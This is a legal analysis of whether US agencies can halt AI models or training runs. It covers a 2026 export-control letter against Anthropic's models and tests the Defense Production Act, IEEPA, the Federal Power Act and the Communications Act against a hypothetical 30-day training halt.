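The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license. That example strongly supports acting by letter.

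However, Section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process that the section sets out. That process involves several departments and a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it. Kessler later testified that BIS's letter had no interagency review and did not need one, because the department handles such letters differently from license applications. His answer explains how BIS sends letters, but not how the government identified the two models as an emerging technology.

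The department could cite its November 2018 notice, which listed AI among possible emerging technologies. But the notice is weak support for a control on two named models, because the department was only seeking public comment on how to identify such technologies.

The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for instance to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and the article calls the breadth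 of the June order unprecedented.

The regulation names certain countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The government could explain this by the risk of diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada and Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities. That argument is reasonable for the general public but much weaker for Anthropic's own employees, whom the company can identify and supervise. The department exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

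### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. The Export Control Reform Act defines an export as either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the text of the answer crosses the border.

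Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. He distinguished three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff.
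- The model's answers might count as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might meet that definition.
- Access to the running model is the hardest case, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet.

Rozenshtein concluded that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

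*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written with access to the letter's text, is more skeptical. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees no weights, architecture or source code. The essay also finds little support in the letter for the theory about answers. The letter named the models as the controlled items and did not identify which answers were dangerous or which other items those answers could help someone develop.

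The department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with much effort, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because the regulations contain no similar exclusion for AI models.

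The two analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest, since Rozenshtein also found it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay has the better argument about the order the department issued. Rozenshtein's reading would better support a narrower order, such as one requiring a license for particular kinds of cybersecurity answers.

BIS's earlier positions also weaken the department's case. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted in June 2026 that the opinions were still on the bureau's website and that companies widely relied on them. The November rule did not directly abandon this position, but it "materially narrows" the exemption by controlling the supply of chips for certain remote services, according to the law firm Wiley's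 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If remote use were an export, the bureau would hardly have needed to control it through the supply of chips. The rule also removed the entry for AI model weights from the list of controlled items.

### The best reading and the bill in Congress

The statute's own definition of an export uses the word "release", so a judge applying *Loper Bright* would look for the best reading of that word. The judge would probably conclude that a company does not release a technology by letting people use it on the company's servers. *Skidmore* respect would not help the department much, because its view in June contradicted the view it had held for the previous 17 years.

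The department's opponents could use the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, five months before the letter, to support their case. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as showing that legislators believed BIS lacked this power. In the June letter, the department seems to assume that BIS already had it.

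The bill matches BIS's published opinions, and together they are good evidence of how people understood the law before June. Under the major questions doctrine, such a bill also counts as a sign that the agency claims an extraordinary power. But the bill is not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, for the reason Justice Kagan gave in *West Virginia*, and legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt.

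Other signs support the same conclusion. The department had never used export law to control access to an AI model, and Anthropic says the order affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. But keeping technology from foreign militaries is the central purpose of export law, and Congress wrote section 4817 for emerging technologies.

Justice Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs might cover the order, because the regulation concerns foreign intelligence services. But the letter also restricted foreign nationals living in America, and in practice it cut off American customers. A license requirement for users in the countries named in section 744.22 would have fit the exception much better. It would also have been harder to obey, because Anthropic would have had to stop people in those countries from connecting through other countries.

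### When an agency interprets its own regulation

To issue the letter, the department also had to interpret its own regulations, for instance to decide whether access to a model "reveals" technology. The leading case on interpreting regulations is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which *Loper Bright*, a case about statutes, did not overrule.

James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, sought disability benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs. His claim depended on what the word "relevant" meant in one of the department's regulations. The Supreme Court kept the old practice of deferring to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but it attached several conditions. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation. If the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous, the judge defers only if the agency's reading

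- is reasonable,
- is the agency's official position,
- draws on its expertise, and
- reflects its fair and considered judgment.

The last condition rules out a reading that an agency invents for a lawsuit or that unfairly surprises the people it regulates.

The June letter meets some of these conditions. The Secretary signed it, so it was presumably an official position, and judging what a foreign military could do with a technology is part of the department's expertise. The department would have more trouble showing genuine ambiguity, because it stated in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It would also struggle with the last condition, because companies had organized their business around the three advisory opinions, which the letter did not mention, as far as the published accounts show.

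The department could answer that the letter surprised Anthropic but did not punish it for past conduct. The Supreme Court has been most concerned about surprise when an agency seeks such penalties, as in a 2012 case about overtime pay for drug company salespeople. This answer has some force, but the change of position would still suggest that the department decided in a hurry. Even full deference under *Kisor* would not make the order lawful if the statute excludes remote access, because a regulation cannot give an agency more power than Congress did.

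An agency planning to halt a facility should therefore check which text its power depends on. If the statute says "facility" and a regulation defines the word, a court will not defer to the agency on whether the definition is lawful, but it may give some deference to how the agency applies the definition to an unusual site.

### Suing under a statute that excludes the APA

These arguments were hard to make in court because section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under the export control provisions from most of the APA, including its rules on rulemaking, hearings, license protections (section 558) and judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot use the APA to ask a court to set aside an export order as arbitrary, or to postpone it under section 705. Section 706, on which *Loper Bright* relied, does not apply either.

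One option is an ultra vires claim, a suit outside the APA arguing that an official acted wholly beyond their statutory powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged a license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. They could not use the ordinary review procedure because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, so they argued that the Commission had acted ultra vires. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh compared it to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last-second throw in football. The Court held that an ultra vires claim succeeds only if an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition, and that the claim is unavailable if another law gives the challenger an adequate route to court.

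The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar test to export law in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020 the department cited alleged forced labor when it put a textile company from Xinjiang on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The company argued that the statute does not allow a listing on human rights grounds. The court allowed the claim to proceed outside the APA but refused an injunction, because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

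A judge could thus believe that the department misread "release" and still uphold the June letter if the mistake was not obvious enough. No provision of the Export Control Reform Act expressly bars BIS from regulating remote access. The strongest ultra vires argument is probably procedural, since section 4817 requires an interagency process and public comment before the government identifies an emerging technology. The department would say that the challenger is only complaining about a missed step and that section 744.22 gave it independent authority.

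This makes it easier to accept the prediction in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) that courts will probably keep upholding broad security findings by BIS. But that comment is about the Entity List, a list of threatening foreign persons that the statute tells the department to keep. Congress gave no such explicit instruction about remote access to AI models.

The tariff ruling offers challengers a little hope. The President is not an agency under the APA, but the Supreme Court still interpreted IEEPA in the ordinary way, without looking for a specific prohibition on tariffs. But importers could sue in a specialized trade court with its own statutory authority to hear such cases, while challengers to an export license letter have no equivalent.

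### Constitutional claims and the risk of disobeying

Section 4821 does not prevent a company from claiming that an order violates the Constitution. Courts hesitate to read any statute as barring such claims unless Congress says so plainly.

A company's most natural argument against a halt order is due process. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. Anthropic could have made a similar argument, because it says the letter contained no specifics. The government would have replied that an emergency justified acting first and explaining later.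 A company that wins on this claim usually gets a better procedure, not a ruling that the agency lacks the power.

A First Amendment claim can go further if the government acted to punish speech. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally and found that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

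That ruling did not concern the June letter, for which the evidence of retaliation is weaker. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. But the Commerce Department acted after a specific report about Fable 5's safeguards and withdrew the order once Anthropic improved them.

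Anthropic could also have ignored the letter and challenged its legality if the government prosecuted. A criminal court would have to decide for itself whether serving a foreign user is an export, and it would normally resolve serious doubt in the defendant's favor. But a willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Few executives would take that risk to get a better standard of review, so such a letter is effective even when its legal basis is doubtful.

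### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers brought the challenge. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers that depend on Anthropic's models. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

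Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Harvard essay adds that Legion's complaint described Fable 5 and its answers as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

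The department withdrew the order one week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

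To obtain an injunction, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without one, and that fairness and the public interest favored granting one. It had good evidence of harm, but *Changji Esquel*, which binds federal trial judges in Washington, made it hard for Legion to show that it was likely to win. The government would also have cited *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because the public interest in military readiness outweighed probable harm to whales.

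### Stop-work orders against offshore wind projects

In 2025 and early 2026 the Interior Department also ordered companies to stop work on national security grounds, but those companies could challenge the orders under the APA. The department leases seabed for wind farms and can suspend work on them. In April 2025 it stopped Empire Wind, off New York, and in August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 percent complete. On December 22 it suspended five projects for 90 days, citing classified reports about national security risks, including interference with radar.

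| Project | Order | End of the halt | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind | April 16, 2025 | Department lifted it, May 19 | 33 |
| Revolution Wind | August 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, September 22 | 31 |
| Revolution Wind | December 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, January 12 | 21 |
| Empire Wind | December 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, January 15 | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | December 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, January 16 | 25 |
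| Vineyard Wind 1 | December 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, January 27 | 36 |
| Sunrise Wind | December 22, 2025 | Court let work resume, February 2 | 42 |

The companies won interim relief in all six cases that reached a ruling, mainly because the judges thought the orders were probably arbitrary. In the first Revolution Wind case, the Interior Department had approved the project after years of review and then stopped it without properly explaining the new danger. In the Empire Wind case in January, Judge Carl Nichols observed that the security concern seemed to be about running the turbines rather than building them.

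The same mismatch could defeat an order against an AI company. If the danger arises only when the public uses a model, the agency would have to explain why it stopped the training rather than the release. The example order is open to this objection unless the Secretary finds a danger in the training run itself, such as the risk that someone could steal the model before release.

Legion could not rely on any of these grounds. The wind companies could win by showing that the government had explained its decisions poorly, even though the Interior Department clearly had some power to suspend work. The June letter gave hardly any explanation and departed from years of published opinions. Those are serious faults under the APA, but under the Export Control Reform Act they matter only if they help prove a constitutional violation or a clear breach of the statute.

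### Halts that end before a court can rule

The six rulings for the wind companies came an average of 30 days after the orders, which is how long the example order would last. Three of the six took more than 30 days, so a halt of that length would have expired first. The June order lasted 18 days, and the fastest of the six rulings took 21. Even if Legion had sued under the APA on the first morning with an excellent case, it might not have obtained an injunction before the order ended.

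Delay was expensive for the wind companies too. Revolution Wind's developer estimated that the first halt cost it about $2.3 million a day, or roughly $71 million over 31 days. Companies can seldom recover such losses from the government, even if a court later finds the order unlawful. That helps them prove irreparable harm, but it also means the government pays little for an unlawful order.

A short halt can also bring lasting changes. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government early access to future models while the order was in force or as it ended. Other companies responded too. On June 26 OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release its next models to a small group of partners. Steptoe reports that the White House had approved about 20 organizations. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict the models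 of developers who don't follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order on AI, and that the industry now knows this.

Some of these changes may be good. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. But if the June order was unlawful, the government obtained the changes with a power it did not have, and no judge had the chance to rule on the order.

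Withdrawing an order does not always end a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List and argued that his case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Courts may also decide a dispute that is likely to recur but would end each time before they could resolve it. A company could rely on both rules after a brief halt, especially since Kessler has suggested that the department could impose such restrictions again. But it would have to keep paying lawyers after its service had returned, and Legion had little reason to do that.

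## Testing other existing statutes

Export control law let the Commerce Department restrict two models by letter, but it gives the government little power to stop training inside the United States. An official who wanted to halt a domestic facility would probably turn next to one of four older laws: the Defense Production Act of 1950, IEEPA, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, or section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934.

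The same five questions apply to each law. What do its operative words authorize? How has the government used it? Does it cover a facility in the United States? Which signs of a major question would a halt have? How would a court probably rule? The test case is again a 30-day order to stop training at the site with 100,000 accelerators, but without the invented statute to authorize it.

### Allocating a data center

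The Defense Production Act gives the President two main powers over private industry, both in section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code). He can make a company accept a defense contract and perform it before its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

A data center is a facility, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could therefore describe a halt as allocating the site away from a dangerous use. It also has a precedent in the War Production Board's October 1942 order closing nonessential gold mines, issued when the wartime allocation statute had almost the same wording as section 101. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners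 no compensation.

The Commerce Department's regulations also help, because they allow an allocation "directive" that can make a company stop producing something or prohibit the use of selected facilities. But they reserve allocation for cases where supply falls short of what national defense requires.

The company would base its defense on that limit. The War Production Board closed the gold mines so that miners and machinery could be used to produce copper and other metals that the war effort needed. The example order would leave the chips idle for 30 days without freeing them for anyone else. In ordinary English, to allocate a thing is to assign it to some person or use, and the order only takes the chips away from their current use.

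The Act's history supports the company. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that in 1953 Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire, including the one that let the government requisition property. That year Congress also largely ended the use of section 101 to control the civilian market. The President may now control the general distribution of a material there only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant dislocation and hardship. This limit does not mention facilities, so it would not directly block a halt, but it does show that Congress worries about shortages when it grants this power.

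Recent Presidents have used the Act to increase supplies. President Trump prioritized medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Biden sped up production of vaccines and infant formula, as *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* recounts. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to boost weapon supplies after the conflict with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries in October.

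A halt would therefore show several signs of a major question. It would put a 1950 law to a new use on a subject of national controversy, and the power claimed could reach any data center in the country. The phrase "deem necessary or appropriate" was not enough to uphold similar claims in the eviction and student loan cases. A court would probably strike down the example order.

The government could lawfully displace a training run by using its power to set priorities, but only if the defense work is real. If the Defense Department needed the site's chips for 30 days, perhaps to test its own networks for weaknesses that AI could exploit, it could place a priority contract, and the company would have to put its training aside. The government would pay about $216 million for the work, at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

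Section 101(c) of the Act also lets the President allocate equipment to maximize domestic energy supplies if he finds the equipment scarce, critical and essential. An order could, for instance, send transformers to utilities before a new data center received any. That would delay new computing capacity but wouldn't stop a facility already running.

As of December 5, 2026, the allocation power is in force, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The latest extension moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed it in early September as part of a stopgap funding law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A 30-day halt issued on December 5 would still have 24 days to run if the Act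 expired on December 11.

Four sections of the Act have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. They include the provisions on voluntary agreements among companies and on reviews of foreign investment, but not the main allocation power or the power to gather information. A 1975 law separately preserves the energy provision. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a pending bill that would change the Act's structure.

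### The 2023 reporting requirement

The government has already used the Defense Production Act on frontier AI, though much more modestly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and on any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Developers had to describe their training plans, their security for the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Cluster owners had to give each cluster's location and computing power.

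The example site stands right at the cluster threshold. Running at its full theoretical speed, it would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. Training runs rarely get close to that speed. At 40 percent of it the site would need 29 days, so a 30-day halt prevents roughly enough training to produce one model that the order would have covered.

President Biden relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defense. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

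Requiring reports was a smaller claim of power than ordering a halt would be. Section 705 explicitly mentions reports, whereas the authority for a halt under section 101 depends on what "allocate" can mean. The reporting requirement also did not stop any training runs, and complying mainly took staff time. The government had long used section 705 to survey industries, so the practice was familiar even though the subject was new.

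Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, and that safety tests on commercial models have little to do with that. The objection has some force against the demand for test results, but less against the demand for data on clusters, because the country's computing capacity is plainly part of its industrial base. No court ruled on either demand before the order ended.

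A future reporting requirement could supply the evidence for a halt, but the authority to order one would have to come from elsewhere. Inspections under section 705 could also help an agency verify compliance with a lawful order under the Act, such as a priority contract. A standing presidential order, printed in the U.S. Code, limits the related subpoena power by requiring a designated official to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before anyone issues a subpoena.

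### Blocking property with a foreign interest

IEEPA uses stronger language, allowing the President to "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property and to "block" property "during the pendency of an investigation". The blocking power is closer to a temporary halt than almost anything else in existing law, because the government can freeze property first and establish the facts afterwards. The tariff ruling did not weaken either power.

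IEEPA is difficult to use here because it requires a foreign threat, a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property. Section 1701(b) lets the President use these powers only to deal with the threat for which the emergency was declared, and it requires a new declaration for each new threat (statute text published by the Brennan Center, 2020). The President could not, for example, use an emergency declared over drug trafficking to stop a training run.

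IEEPA can reach property inside the United States. In 2001 the Treasury Department froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated possible links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned the money itself. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit refused to lift the freeze, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in money that the charity held for them.

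The government might try to extend that reasoning to an AI company in which a foreign state's investment fund owns shares, but a shareholder does not own the company's buildings or chips. If a few foreign shares were enough, the President could freeze almost any large American business, and a claim to such broad power would itself suggest a major question. The government would have a much easier case if a Chinese company owned or rented the data center.

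Stopping a service raises another problem under IEEPA, which does not let the President regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Judge Carl Nichols blocked the restrictions, in part because TikTok's users exchange informational materials. Legion argued in its lawsuit that a model's answers also count. No court has decided that question, but text is an obvious candidate. A company could not use this exemption as easily against a training halt, since training at a single site mostly moves data between machines at that site.

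The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter considered IEEPA as an alternative basis for the letter and found that it fit even worse than export law. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which suggests that remote computing can be a prohibited transaction. But the most relevant existing emergency, which President Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American information technology, mainly concerns imports. It also requires agencies to determine which countries or people are foreign adversaries.

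A court would probably strike down the example order under IEEPA if the danger were domestic and the company American. It would probably uphold a temporary freeze of computing controlled by a hostile government if the President had declared an emergency over that threat. Such a freeze would be an ordinary sanction, and a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine, if the Supreme Court adopts one, would further help the government.

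### Cutting off the electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act would appeal to an official who needs to act quickly, because it allows orders "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The text assigns the power to a commission, but the Energy Department now exercises it. The department may act during a war, or when it finds an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating facilities, "or other causes".

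The department may then require temporary connections and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. These measures all make electricity flow, and the list does not mention disconnecting a customer.

The department has used its most notable recent orders to keep old power plants open. In May 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, eight days before its planned closure, and then renewed the order for up to 90 days at a time. It issued a similar order for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. An order that may conflict with environmental law must expire within 90 days, but the department can renew it.

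In at least one order, issued before a severe winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. A data center that switches to its own generators reduces demand on the grid and can keep computing. The order therefore addressed where the sites got their power and did not regulate what they computed.

During a real shortage, an agency could plausibly argue that "delivery" includes deciding who receives electricity. The example site draws about 180 to 225 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead, and an order might direct that power to homes and hospitals during a cold night. Such an order would have to end when the shortage did, usually long before 30 days. The same statute requires utilities to plan for shortages so that they treat all customers "without undue prejudice or disadvantage".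 This duty falls on utilities and not on the department, but a judge would notice that Congress did not want utilities to single out a customer.

To cut off a customer for what it computes, the department would have to treat dangerous AI as one of the "other causes". The causes listed before this phrase all concern the supply of and demand for electricity. A court would probably interpret the phrase in light of those causes, as the Supreme Court did with "other measures" in the eviction case. Even if the court accepted that there was an emergency, it would still have to read a power to disconnect into four words that describe supply. The department also has no expertise in judging AI models and no history of using electricity to control customers' business.

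The example order would almost certainly fail under section 202(c). It would also be a poor way to stop training, because some facilities generate their own power and cutting the site's power would also end its service to users.

### Closing a communication facility in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the only one of the four laws that expressly lets the government close a facility. According to the U.S. Code, once the President proclaims a state or threat of war, he may, if he considers it necessary for national security and defense, "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed.

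Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A congressional committee report explained that the President had been able to take over wire and radio systems during the First World War, but that the authority was no longer in force. Roosevelt (1942) cited the new provision in an order of March 6, 1942. If the government relied on any of the other three laws, companies could now cite section 706 against it, because the section shows that Congress can write "closing" when it wants to let the President close facilities.

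Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* reports that some people have read section 706 as a "kill switch" for the internet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says the section's powers are available in wartime or a national emergency. That is true of the section as a whole, but the trigger depends on the equipment. A national emergency is enough to close a radio station, while closing a wire facility requires a state or threat of war.

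The radio provision also covers other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles, but only if they could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away. Congress added this language in 1951 so that the President could shut off signals an enemy might use to navigate. An accelerator's clock runs at one or two billion cycles a second, which is within the frequency range, but a data center's chips cannot serve as a navigational aid.

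The government would therefore need the wire provision, which would cover a data center only if it is a facility for wire communication. The *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, together with all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission".

The government would point out that a data center receives prompts and sends answers over cables, and that accelerators exchange signals by cable throughout a training run. The company would reply that "incidental" describes things that serve a transmission, such as a telegraph office or a telephone exchange, whereas the cables in a data center serve the computing. If every building where machines exchange signals qualified, the President could close nearly every office and factory in the country during a war.

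The company probably has the better argument, especially about training, when communication is mainly within the site. The government's argument is stronger for a site that answers users' questions, and strongest for equipment in the same building that carries internet traffic for others. The Sixth Circuit's decision on net neutrality depended on different definitions, but it suggests that judges will closely examine such categories in the Communications Act.

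A court would strike down the order in peacetime because the statute's trigger would be missing. In a war the outcome is uncertain. The President would be claiming enormous power under a provision that Presidents have hardly used since the 1940s, which weighs against the order, but several justices might relax the major questions doctrine for a wartime order or not apply it at all. If the President proclaimed a threat of war because an enemy was using the site to direct attacks, a court would probably let the closure stand while the case continued.

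The penalties show how old the provision is. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, which the example site's accelerators earn in one minute at $3 per chip-hour. The company's executives would worry more about the prison terms, which run up to one year, or up to 20 years for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### When the stated reason is a pretext

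Each of these laws serves a particular purpose: defense supplies, foreign threats, electricity or war. An official who fears a training run might cite one of those purposes while acting for another reason. A court that noticed could set aside the resulting order even if the statute would otherwise allow it.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the leading case. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it before the Justice Department agreed.

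The Supreme Court held that the law allowed a citizenship question on the census and that the evidence before the Secretary could support one. But it found, by five votes to four, that his stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions". The Court sent the matter back to the department, which ran out of time and printed the forms without the question.

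Courts rarely go this far. Officials often have several motives, and a judge normally accepts the stated one if the record supports it. To get a judge to look behind it, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. This is harder when the government cites national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the President's earlier statements about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security purpose.

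An agency that disguised a halt could still leave plenty of evidence of its real purpose. If the Energy Department cited a shortage of electricity but cut off only the example site, the company would ask why New Carlisle, which has about seven times the power, stayed connected. If the Defense Department placed a priority contract and then let the chips sit idle, the contract would look like a cover for the halt. An official's interview about the dangers of the model could hurt the government's case as much as any internal email.

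The pretext argument depends mainly on the APA's requirement of reasoned decisions, so it works against an agency head but much less well against an export control order or the President, who is not an agency. IEEPA and section 706 give their powers to the President himself, although he can delegate them. He has conditionally delegated the section 706 powers to the director of the White House science office.

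If the agency admits that it wants to stop a dangerous training run, it gives its real reason, but none of these four laws clearly covers that reason. If it instead gives a reason that one of the laws does cover, it has to prove that the reason is real. An honest explanation for the example order would therefore be less open to a charge of pretext, but a court would probably find that the agency lacked the authority to issue the order.

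### How the four laws compare

The rulings in the table concern the 30-day training halt at an American company's site, unless the entry describes another situation.

| Law and operative words | Main use | Reaches a domestic facility? | Signs of a major question | Probable ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | Increasing supplies | Yes | Old law, new use, power over a whole industry | Strike down a bare halt; uphold a priority contract for real defense work |
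| IEEPA: "prevent or prohibit" | Sanctions | Only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property | Few against a hostile foreign owner; many against an American company | Strike down; probably uphold a freeze of computing that a hostile government controls |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c): "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" | Keeping power plants available | Only its electricity | No expertise in AI, new use, unrelated purpose | Strike down |
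| Communications Act, section 706: "closing of any facility or station for wire communication" | Control of networks in the Second World War | Doubtful for training, more plausible for serving users | Long disuse, enormous reach | Strike down in peacetime; uncertain in war |

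## Writing the power to halt into a statute

No existing law clearly allows a federal agency to stop a training run at an American company's site because the run is dangerous, so Congress would have to grant that power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about restrictions on AI development generally, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Much would then depend on the statute's wording. Congress has written halt powers for other industries, which a drafter can copy or avoid.

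### Three halts that Congress has written

The Mine Act of 1977 gives Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspectors the power to halt work in terms that leave little to interpretation. Under 30 U.S.C. § 817(a), an inspector who finds that "an imminent danger exists" must determine which area of the mine it affects and issue "an order requiring the operator" to withdraw almost everyone from that area until the danger and its causes are gone. Section 802(j), which MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook* reprints, defines imminent danger as any condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before someone can correct it.

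The U.S. Code requires the inspector to sign the order and describe the conditions and the area in detail. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to review it, but neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief.

The aviation power in 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c) is much broader. It applies when the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "is of the opinion" that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The Administrator may then "issue orders immediately to meet the emergency", with or without notice. The provision doesn't mention grounding aircraft, and it sets no time limit.

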